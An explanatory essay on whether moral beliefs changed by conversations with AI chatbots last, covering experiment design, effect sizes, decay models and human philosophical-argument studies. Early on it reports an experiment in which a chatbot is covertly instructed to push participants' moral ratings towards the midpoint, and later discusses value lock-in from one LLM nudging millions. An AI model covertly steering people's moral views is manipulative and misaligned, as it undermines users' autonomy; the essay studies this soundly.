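# How long moral beliefs changed by AI arguments last

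## What it means for an AI's argument to change a moral belief, and for the change to last

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. They readily discuss right and wrong, and many people now ask them for advice about family, work and obligations to others. Psychologists have begun to study whether these conversations change people's moral beliefs and, if so, for how long.

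*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. A participant reads one sentence on a screen, for example that a manager promotes his relative despite her poor job performance. The participant rates the act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), then talks about it with a chatbot for five minutes. She does not know that the chatbot has instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. If she gave the act a 7, the chatbot will ask about the pressure the manager was under, or whether anyone can still put the harm right. She rates the act again after the conversation, and once more two weeks later through an emailed link, without talking to the chatbot again.

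Her 7 is a moral judgement, a verdict on a particular case. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines moral judgements as evaluations of someone's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. That definition covers calling the manager unfair but not calling him a dull speaker. A moral belief is what a person holds to be right, wrong, permitted or required, and it may concern this one manager or the favouring of relatives in general. Experimenters cannot observe beliefs, so they use ratings as a stand-in, but a rating can change when the belief has not. The participant may drop from 7 to 5 because she now thinks family loyalty excuses more than she used to think. She may also drop because the conversation led her to picture the relative as a less hopeless employee, even though her view of nepotism is the same.

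An argument is a set of reasons for a conclusion, including reasons posed as questions. Persuasion is any change of view brought about by communication, including through flattery, repetition or the speaker's standing, even when no good reason is given. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) makes the distinction that matters most for AI, between changing your mind because you have weighed the reasons and found them good, and deferring, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. Deferring to a physicist about states of matter is ordinary and sensible, but deference seems odd in ethics. The paper gives the example of someone who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. The two kinds of change often mix, and a rating on a nine-point scale doesn't show which has occurred.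 But a person who has understood a reason can apply it to other questions and drop it when she meets a better one, while a person who has deferred has only the conclusion and a memory of where it came from.

### Four things "lasting" can mean

Suppose the participant moves from 7 to 5. Saying that the change lasted most plainly means that she still answers 5 at the follow-up, which measures the same people again after days, weeks or months without further persuasion. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of persistence as a sign that people have internalised a view, as opposed to public compliance, where people adjust their answers to avoid conflict or gain a reward but privately think what they thought before. That inference is fair up to a point, since two weeks later the participant no longer has a chatbot to please. But she may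 remember answering 5 and repeat it to be consistent.

A change can also spread to new cases. Another act in the same experiment is a judge taking on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. If the participant now thinks that closeness excuses some partiality, she should soften towards the judge as well, but not if she only came to see one manager more kindly. Lyu and colleagues ran a test of this sort. Their participants discussed moral dilemmas with an LLM that reasoned either from rules (deontology) or from overall consequences (utilitarianism), and then rated eleven proposed public policies, including compulsory organ donation and government surveillance, that the LLM had not argued for. Because participants rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, the test measures how far a change spreads but not how long the spread lasts.

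A changed belief can also last in the sense of resisting counter-arguments. A new opinion can survive for months only because nobody challenges it, then collapse at the first objection. For example, the colleague who should have had the promotion might tell the participant how losing it affected him. Social psychologists treat resistance, persistence and influence on behaviour as parts of attitude strength, which the review *Attitude Strength* (2023) describes as "what makes attitudes durable and impactful".

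Finally, the change may show in conduct, such as whether she speaks up when her manager favours a nephew, or passes over her own cousin for a job. Experimenters often ask questions that come closer to conduct. Teng and colleagues asked how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and Lyu and colleagues asked how likely people were to vote for each policy. The answers are still statements on a questionnaire, and what people do can differ a good deal from what they say they believe is right. This difference is usually called the belief–behaviour gap.

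None of these guarantees the others. The participant could answer 5 for the rest of her life without ever treating anyone differently, or she could return to 7 but still let the next case of favouritism pass because she has heard the excuses. Most experiments measure only the later rating, so when a paper's title mentions a lasting moral change, it nearly always refers to a change in that rating.

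### Reading the numbers

Imagine that 200 people rate the manager on a scale from 0 to 100. Half then talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade them. The other half, the control group, chat about cats and dogs. Their ratings show what would have happened without the persuasion. These averages are invented.

| Group | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 70 | 58 | 61 |
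| Control | 70 | 68 | 67 |

The control group's ratings drift down even though nobody argued with its members, because people soften on a second look or use the scale a little differently the next time. The immediate effect is therefore the gap between the groups right after the conversation, 68 minus 58, or 10 percentage points (pp). At the follow-up, the gap is 67 minus 61, or 6 pp. A percentage point is one point on a 0 to 100 scale or, for a yes-or-no question, one person in a hundred. One step on a 1 to 9 scale equals 12.5 pp.

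The share retained is the later effect divided by the immediate one, here 6/10, or 60 per cent. Ignoring the control group would mean comparing an immediate fall of 12 points with a later fall of 9, which gives 75 per cent and is too high.

Studies use different scales, but a standardised effect, usually written *d*, makes them roughly comparable. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers about the manager have a standard deviation of 20 points, the immediate effect is 10/20, or *d* = 0.5. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average persuaded participant would be more lenient than about 69 per cent of the control group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers who measure the same people twice sometimes divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes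 instead. This is often smaller than the standard deviation of the answers, so the same shift in opinion gives a larger *d*.

A confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of participants could have thrown the estimate off. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 15.5 points for the immediate effect and from about 0.5 to 11.5 for the two-week effect. The true effect after two weeks might therefore be close to zero or as large as the first-day estimate, so "60 per cent retained" is much less precise than it sounds. Small studies of persistence all have this problem, because the share retained combines the uncertainty of two measurements.

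### Why argument might fail, and why it might work

Psychologists disagreed about the power of moral argument well before chatbots arrived. The best-known sceptical position is Haidt's social intuitionist model. In this model, a person who hears of an act has an intuition, a sudden sense that it is good or bad, without being aware of weighing anything, and the judgement comes directly from that intuition. Reasoning, which is conscious and effortful, mostly comes later, to defend the judgement already made. Haidt points to interviews in which Americans and Brazilians considered offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most said that nobody had been hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong.

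The theory is called "social" because other people strongly influence a person's moral judgements. Haidt proposes that one person's reasoning can influence another's judgement by triggering new, emotionally charged intuitions, and that the argument's logic has little effect. Knowing that friends or allies have condemned something also influences people directly, without any argument. People can also reason their way to a judgement that contradicts their intuition, or form a new intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but Haidt thinks both are rare outside philosophy. People are especially resistant to changing attitudes that define who they are. When students with firm opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides, they readily accepted the findings they liked and looked for flaws in the rest.

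The most useful idea in Haidt's paper for the question of duration is the "dual attitude". When a reasoned verdict conflicts with a strong intuition, a person may state the verdict but keep the intuition. A participant with a dual attitude would sincerely answer 5 at the end of the conversation, then drift back towards 7 once she forgot the reasons. An LLM might do even worse than a human arguer. Lyu and colleagues note that people see machines as having no feelings, which many regard as essential to morality, and that people tend to distrust advice from algorithms.

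Rationalists reply that people do have these intuitions, but that reasoning informs them. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argue that earlier reasoning shapes intuitions. A teacher who is angry at a student for missing an exam feels immediate sympathy on learning of a death in the student's family, because the teacher now understands the situation differently. They add that ordinary people do wrestle with moral questions that neither evolution nor upbringing readily answers, such as how much to give to charity or whether to permit stem cell research. May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, goes further and counts much of intuition as fast, unconscious reasoning, since people's moral judgments depend on how much harm an act did and whether the agent intended it. On this account, a moving film about refugees changes minds by directing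 attention to suffering that viewers had not taken in. May also describes consistency reasoning, in which people discover that they judge two similar cases differently for no good reason. For example, someone who condemns cruelty to pets but accepts factory farming might find that the cuteness of pets explains most of the difference.

If that is how moral minds change, an LLM has some advantages. It can produce the awkward parallel case on request, answer the objection a person actually has, and keep a line of reasoning straight through a long conversation. Lyu and colleagues add that people resist moral persuasion partly because they suspect the persuader of an agenda, and that many see an LLM as having none. (In the nepotism experiment, of course, the chatbot had one.)

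The dispute continues. *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), a reply to a proposal that reasoning and intuition be treated as equal partners, argues that they are far from equal. Still, the two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Haidt expects people to converge when at least one of them starts without a strong intuition, but to move little when both start with strong opposing ones, as over abortion. The nepotism case involves mild intuitions, because Teng and colleagues chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale. A change of rating there fits either theory. A lasting change on a question that people feel strongly about would be much stronger evidence against intuitionism.

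The persistence of a change does not by itself favour either theory. An argument could trigger a new intuition that lasts for years. Reasoning could also have a lasting effect. Pizarro and Bloom suggest that once a person has thought through stem-cell research, every later response to it may be quick and automatic. Both theories therefore allow a five-minute conversation to have a permanent effect, but they disagree about what would have to happen during it.

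### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs a society for a very long time and is hard to revise. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) quotes a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who place global lock-in at the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. How long individual changes in belief last matters for lock-in because a single LLM could influence hundreds of millions of people. If it nudges them all in the same direction and the changes last, they can accumulate without anyone renewing them. If the changes fade within weeks, they can shape a society's long-term values only while the conversations continue, or if someone builds the new opinion into a law or an institution before it fades.

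## How to test whether a changed moral belief lasts

To test whether a conversation with an AI changes a moral belief and how long the change lasts, researchers first measure the belief, then divide people at random into two groups. One group talks with an AI about the belief and the other talks with it about something else. The researchers measure everyone's belief straight after the conversation and again after a stated interval, and they keep track of who drops out. This design rules out other explanations for people's answers. Someone who condemns a practice in January and accepts it in April, with a chatbot conversation in between, may answer such questions differently from week to week anyway, repeat what she remembers saying last time, or want to help the researchers.

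### Choosing the belief and measuring it beforehand

Researchers should test beliefs that can still change measurably on the rating scale. If a participant already rates an act's wrongness at 95 out of 100, a chatbot arguing that the act is wrong can raise the rating by only 5 points, so its arguments will seem weak even if they are good. Researchers should also decide in advance which question will be the main measure of change. If they ask twenty questions and report the one whose answers changed most, chance probably exaggerated that change. The effect will then shrink at the follow-up because the same luck doesn't repeat, and researchers could mistake this for a fading belief.

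The first measurement matters because people often change their moral judgements even when nobody tries to persuade them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave mostly British participants six dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then answered the same six dilemmas about a week later, with no attempt at persuasion in between. Among the 288 people in the analysis, 49 per cent of answers changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way round. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, on a scale where the largest possible change is six. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one answer.

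The correlation between the first and second answers averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly their places relative to one another and 0 that the first answers didn't help predict the second. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to dilemmas about killing one to save five were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about morality, even though the dilemmas are further from ordinary moral opinions.

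Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third session another week later, with 241 of the same people, to check whether people had changed their answers because they had thought about the dilemmas during the week and found better ones. If so, they should have kept their new answers. But the odds of changing an answer between the second and third sessions were about three times as high for people who had already changed it between the first and second. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for only about a sixth of the changes. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* leaves open whether people's moral judgements fluctuate, for instance with tiredness or mood, or whether the scale measures steady judgements badly.

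One in seven participants switched sides without talking to a chatbot, so the same rate after a chatbot conversation would not be evidence that the chatbot persuaded anyone. On the least stable of the six dilemmas, one in five switched. Researchers should compare group averages instead of counting the people who switched, because random changes in both directions mostly cancel out in the average of a large group.

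### Separating rules from outcomes

A single rating also doesn't show what kind of change took place. Someone who becomes more willing to accept a harmful act for the sake of a good result may have come to care more about results, or less about the rule against doing harm. Researchers can try to tell these apart with process dissociation, a method from memory research that compares situations where two mental processes favour the same answer with situations where they favour different ones (*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*).

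*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a typical pair of dilemmas. In one, townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them if a baby cries, and someone could smother the baby to keep it quiet. Researchers call this version incongruent because smothering the baby would lead to a better outcome but break a rule against killing. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so smothering the baby would be wrong by either standard. Participants usually judge ten such pairs.

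The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When outcomes do not decide the matter, she follows the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise she accepts the harm. She therefore rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma with probability U + (1 − U) × D, because either way of thinking leads her to reject it. In an incongruent dilemma only the rule does, so the probability is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) leaves D. These are the two equations that Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, examine:

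U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

P(reject | congruent) is the share of congruent dilemmas in which the person calls the harm unacceptable. The table shows how an invented participant answers before a conversation with a chatbot, and two ways she might answer afterwards.

| | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
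| Before | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| After, more weight on outcomes | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| After, less weight on the rule | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the participant has become more willing to accept harm even when little good comes of it. A researcher who looked only at the incongruent dilemmas might wrongly conclude in this case that the chatbot had made her more utilitarian, because the score falls from 5 to 3 in both cases.

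The method works only if participants read the dilemmas as the researchers intended. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, 78.5 per cent of participants accepted the abortion in a congruent dilemma that both ways of thinking were supposed to reject, so the researchers had to drop that pair. In the remaining pairs, participants accepted 48.8 per cent of the harms in the incongruent versions and 15.9 per cent in the congruent ones. If we treat the whole group as one person, these rates give a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.76.

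A more serious problem is that the two scores are far less reliable than psychologists normally require of a test that compares individuals, as Kunnari and colleagues found using answers from 1,010 people. The equations also give every dilemma the same weight, whether it involves choosing which pedestrian to hit with a car or killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war. These errors partly cancel out across a group, so the method is more reliable for comparing averages, which is how Lyu and colleagues used it in their experiments with rule-based and outcome-based LLMs. Even then, D can't be calculated for a person who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because their U is exactly 1 and the equation for D requires dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues left out the five people who gave such wholly utilitarian answers, who may include some of those the utilitarian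 LLM influenced most.

### Random assignment and an unrelated conversation

People who choose to discuss ethics with a chatbot may already be more curious or more doubtful than those who don't. Researchers who compared these two groups could mistake this difference for an effect of the conversation. Randomly assigning people to have the conversation or not gives both groups roughly the same mix of people. If researchers also measure everyone's beliefs beforehand, they can correct for differences that remain by chance. When first and later answers correlate at 0.66, this correction reduces the uncertainty of the estimated effect by about a quarter, as much as recruiting three-quarters more participants would.

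The control group also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose the average rating of an act is 50. Someone who rates it 80 probably condemns it more than most people do, but she probably also answered higher than usual that day. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.66, people who start 30 points above the average will, as a group, be only about 20 points above it the next time, even if they hear no arguments. This matters a lot in the nepotism experiment, where regression would push high ratings down and low ratings up, as the chatbot's arguments were meant to do. Only a comparison with control participants who started from similar ratings can show how much of the change came from the conversation.

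Regression to the mean can also make a change seem to fade faster than it does. If researchers follow only the participants whose answers moved furthest during the conversation, some of that movement will be due to chance. That part will disappear by the third measurement even if the participants' beliefs stay the same.

A control group that has no conversation would account for regression to the mean, but only the other group would get ten minutes of friendly attention and perhaps be bored. Giving the control group a conversation on an unrelated topic keeps these the same. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) applied this principle in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Both groups read a philosophy article, could watch a video and met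 for a 50-minute discussion. Because both groups attended an ethics class, attendance alone could not explain a difference in their opinions about meat.

Some experiments have no control group that the AI didn't try to persuade. In the first of two experiments, Lyu and colleagues compared people who had talked with a rule-based LLM to people who had talked with an outcome-based one. A difference between the groups is good evidence that at least one of the LLMs influenced people, but it doesn't show how much either group changed. Any share of the effect that remains at follow-up is therefore a share of the gap between the two groups.

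### Measuring straight away and again later

The measurement right after the conversation shows how much change could later fade, but participants are also most tempted to please the researchers at that point. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case against eating meat can guess which answer the researchers want, and may give it out of politeness. Three months later the politeness has gone, and the researchers will think a belief has faded when the participant never held it. They can reduce the problem by mixing the question with others on unrelated topics, or by sending the follow-up as a survey with no visible link to the conversation.

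Participants who remember and repeat their last answer make a change look more durable than it is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names in their dilemmas between sessions so that participants would be less likely to recognise them, and Lyu and colleagues waited two weeks, partly so that memories of earlier answers would weaken. A control group does not solve this, because its members also repeat their last answers, so the difference between the groups persists. A better remedy is to skip the immediate question for a random half of each group. If that half shows the same effect at the follow-up as the other half, the effect does not depend on remembering an earlier answer.

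Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been swapped for another, shows how far people will go to stay consistent with what they think they said. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email to fight terrorism. The statements on the first page of the survey were printed on a slip of paper held on by weak glue. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the ratings the participant had just given. Someone who had agreed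 that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed. Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original views judged that 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the end of the scale. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, because Hall and colleagues had told participants that they had no moral or political agenda, and anyone could fix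 an answer by saying they must have misread the question.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether changed opinions last. The researchers used a tablet to secretly move two of each person's answers about Swedish political issues to the other side of a 100-point scale. Some participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while others also had to explain them. All of them rated the issues again a few minutes later and after about a week, and the researchers used each person's unaltered answers as the comparison. They waited a week before telling participants about the trick. Another experiment had revealed it immediately, so nobody could tell whether the new opinions would have lasted.

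| | Participants | Shift after minutes | Shift after a week | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 140 | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 36% |
| Second experiment | 232 | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 60% |

These averages include people who noticed the change and corrected it, and whose views hardly moved afterwards. The shift was much larger for answers that participants accepted as their own, and having to explain the false answer added about another 10 points. These participants had persuaded themselves without being given an argument, using reasons they made up on the spot for an opinion they had never held.

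When an AI asks people to explain their moral views, a participant who changes her answer may have persuaded herself while explaining it. Even if the change lasts a week, that does not show that the AI's reasons caused it. To test whether they did, researchers would need another control group whose members explain their views on the same question to a chatbot that does not argue.

Larger commitments may be harder to move in this way. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered the survey answers of 113 Swedish voters during an election campaign so that the answers seemed to favour the opposing coalition. The voters' intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards that coalition on a 100-point scale, while those of a 47-person control group moved 1.7 points. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which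 tried the method in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions.

The researchers must also state how long they waited, because "lasting" can mean a week in one paper and ten months in another. A week is short enough for many participants to remember what they said. During a longer wait, researchers also need the control group to account for outside events. If a slaughterhouse scandal is in the news in the second month, both groups will think worse of meat, and only the difference between them will still reflect the conversation.

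### People who do not come back

Some participants drop out of long follow-ups. If they drop out at random, the estimate only becomes less precise, but those who leave may differ from those who stay, which can bias the estimate. Suppose that after three months half of the persuaded group has gone back to answering 50 and half still answers 60. The group's true average is 55, so with a control group at 52, the effect is 3 points. But if half of those who went back to 50 ignore the invitation, perhaps because the topic no longer interests them, and everyone else replies, the average among those who reply is 56.7 and the effect appears to be 4.7 points.

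Researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group and whether their first answers differed from those of the people who stayed. Equal numbers are some reassurance, but the remaining groups could still differ, because the chatbot could annoy one kind of person while the comparison group's conversation about cats and dogs bores another. As a cautious check, researchers can assume that the effect disappeared completely in everyone who dropped out. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 34 of 160 participants did not complete all three sessions. Dropout of that size would shrink a later effect by about a fifth under this assumption. If a finding still holds under this assumption, dropout is unlikely to have created it.

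Excluding people from the analysis has the same effect as losing them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people, but after absences and failed attention checks only 241 remained for the third session. No one tried to persuade these participants, but in a persuasion trial a long argument could make some people inattentive, and excluding them would leave the more willing listeners. The number of people can also differ between measures. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had usable opinion questionnaires from 1,032 students but food receipts for only 495.

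### A worked trial

In a hypothetical trial, researchers ask people to rate how wrong it is to buy meat from factory farms, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). One group talks with an AI that argues that buying this meat is wrong, while the other talks with the same AI about holiday plans.

| Group | Before | Right after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 50 | 62 | 55 |
| Control | 50 | 52 | 52 |

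The immediate effect is 10 points (62 − 52) and the later effect is 3 points (55 − 52), so 30 per cent of the immediate effect remains.

Suppose the later effect has a standard error of 1.2 points, meaning that chance in who takes part and how they answer typically puts the estimate about that far from the true value. This would be normal for a trial with about 550 people in each group and answers with a standard deviation of 20, if the researchers didn't adjust for the first measurement. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Dividing by the immediate effect of 10 points gives a plausible range of about 6 to 54 per cent for the share retained. The immediate effect is uncertain too, but if its standard error is also 1.2, the range widens only to about 5 to 55 per cent.

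The interval excludes zero, so the researchers could truthfully call the effect statistically significant after three months and give their paper a title about lasting moral change. A reader who saw only the title would not learn that about 70 per cent of the change had disappeared, or that the true loss could be anywhere from about half to nearly all of it.

If people keep 30 per cent of a change on average, that figure also doesn't show how much each person kept. Suppose that everyone moved by 10 points at first. Perhaps everyone kept about a third of the change and is now 3 points higher than they otherwise would be. That remaining change may still be fading. Or perhaps about a third of the participants kept all 10 points and may hold their new opinion for years, while the rest kept nothing.

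Individual answers are too unstable to settle this. If they vary as much as in the dilemmas of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the change in an unpersuaded person's answer from one session to the next has a standard deviation of about 16 points on this scale, so a lasting change of 10 points in one person would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The overall spread of answers doesn't help either. If 30 per cent of people kept the whole change and the rest kept none, the standard deviation would rise from 20 to only about 20.5, which a trial of this size could not detect. The researchers would need to ask several questions about the same belief, to average out some of the noise, and test the same people more than once. If a third of them had changed for good, the same people would keep giving higher answers.

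### The shape of the decline

More than one follow-up also helps to show whether the effect is on its way to zero. The simplest description of fading is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what is left in every equal stretch of time:

E(t) = E0 · 2^(−t/h)

E0 is the immediate effect, E(t) is the effect after time t, and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. In the invented trial, the effect fell from 10 to 3 points in three months, so its half-life was about 1.7 months. If the decline continued at that rate, about a tenth of a point would remain after a year.

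Part of the change may last, however. The second formula adds a share p that never fades, while the remainder decays as before:

E(t) = E0 · [p + (1 − p) · 2^(−t/h)]

With p = 0.2 and a half-life of one month, this formula also gives exactly 3 points at three months. The permanent part contributes 2 points, and the other 8 have halved three times, to 1. The two formulas therefore give the same result at the trial's only follow-up, but almost all their predictions for later times differ.

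| Months since the conversation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fades (h = 1.7 months) | 10 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A fifth lasts (p = 0.2, h = 1 month) | 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

A single follow-up cannot distinguish between these, because one measurement cannot determine both p and h. Adding a measurement at one month would help little, since the curves are less than a point apart then. A measurement at twelve months would be much more useful, but even then the curves are only about 2 points apart. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about three times as many people as in the invented trial, all still responding after a year.

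## What philosophical arguments change when people make them

Well before chatbots could make moral arguments, psychologists and philosophers were testing whether such arguments change people's minds, so their results show what a good argument can do without an AI. They used written passages, thought experiments and ordinary university classes, and some also recorded how people spent their money afterwards.

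### A counterexample to a principle

Philosophers often test a general principle by looking for a case where it implies something almost nobody can accept. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tried this on 195 people recruited online. They used a principle most people say they agree with, that in matters of life and death we should do whatever it takes to save the most lives. The counterexample was the Transplant dilemma, in which someone could save five dying patients by taking one person's organs, which would kill that person. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong.

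In the morning, participants read six short stories and rated how appropriate the action in each was. One group read the Transplant story last. The control group read a different moral story instead and finished with one that had nothing to do with morality. Everyone then rated six statements, including the principle, on a slider without numbers, which made the answers hard to remember. That evening they rated the principle again.

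People who had read the Transplant story agreed with the principle less than the control group did, even though nobody had given participants an argument or pointed out that their answers conflicted. The effect was *d* = 0.79 in the morning and 0.59 about six hours later, so about 75 per cent of it remained. But only 67 of the 195 people came back in the evening, so the 95 per cent interval for the later effect is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.1.

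In a second experiment, some participants did not rate the principle until the evening, so they had no earlier answer to repeat. If the story had no effect, a randomly chosen control participant would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen Transplant participant about half the time. That evening, this happened 80 per cent of the time among people who had rated the principle in the morning and 67 per cent of the time among those who hadn't. The effect therefore didn't depend on people repeating an earlier answer, although repetition may have made it look more durable. Only 53 people were in the groups that skipped the morning rating, so the difference between 80 and 67 per cent could also be due to chance.

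It is less clear that the participants' morals changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they first read the principle. People who agreed with it less after realising that it covered such a killing may only have come to understand it better.

### Reasons for changing a decision

Arguments had much less effect in *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018). Participants read a dilemma, chose one of two options, and then saw reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. When they chose again, people who had seen only opposing reasons switched slightly more often than people who had seen only supporting ones, but most people kept their original decision whatever they had read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better. Stanley found the same bias on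 political issues, where many people who kept their position became more confident in it after considering reasons on both sides.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the contrast with the Transplant experiment. A slider registers shifts in opinion that are too small to change a choice between two options. The opposing reasons could have made many people less sure of their decision without reversing it.

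The source of the conflict may also matter. Horne and colleagues suggest that people can dismiss or distort outside evidence but find it harder to dismiss their own judgements. A participant who has just condemned the transplant can't easily blame the researchers when that judgement conflicts with her principle.

The studies also differed in what people had to give up. The Transplant participants could keep their verdict on a vivid case and weaken their support for an abstract statement, while Stanley and colleagues asked people to abandon their verdict on the case itself. Both results make sense if intuitions about cases are the hardest part of moral thinking to change, as Haidt's model implies.

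Some reasons do change people's verdicts on cases. Stanley (2019) found that people judged taboo-breaking acts more harshly when the researchers drew attention to harm that could have happened but didn't. This is evidence that people respond to reasons, although these reasons supported a condemnation many would have felt anyway.

### Asking people to think harder

If people resist arguments because they answer from intuition, making them reflect might make them more open to arguments. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in two experiments. In the first, people solved three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball (five cents). People who did the puzzles before reading moral dilemmas rated killing one person to save several as more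 acceptable than people who did them afterwards (3.77 versus 3.25 on a seven-point scale).

In the second experiment, participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, then read either a strong or a weak defence of what they did. The strong defence was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to think about it. This seemed to be good evidence against intuitionism, because disgust at incest is a standard example of a moral reaction that reasons supposedly cannot shift.

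Neither result has held up well. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) reviews earlier attempts to repeat the puzzle experiment. One attempt, with about 300 people, produced averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, people who did the puzzles first were slightly less accepting of the killing. The original researchers found the effect again with a different dilemma, but with only about 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts and classes both as failures.

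Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the incest experiment with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to consider the argument. Among the first 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time made a difference. Among another 717, the strong argument worked slightly better than the weak one, but time to reflect still didn't matter. They conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the kind of people tested.

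More reflection doesn't reliably push people towards any one conclusion either. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked people to think about the reasons for their answers to dilemmas, which made them more responsive to moral rules. PsyPost reports that the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same dilemmas twice, a week apart, scores on tests of reflectiveness and open-mindedness didn't predict who changed their answers.

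Telling people what to reflect on seems to work better. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) used a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing which of those affected they will be. For example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth into its path. If you are equally likely to be any of the six, your chance of surviving is five in six if the person is pushed and one in six otherwise. Participants worked through a case this way, then judged the ordinary version, in which they knew who was who. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, the exercise made participants more willing to choose the option that helped the most people. It also made them more likely to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation.

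Like the Transplant story, the exercise gets people to commit to an answer that is relevant to the next question. But the experimenters asked that question immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether anyone was still reasoning impartially a week later.

### A semester of moral philosophy

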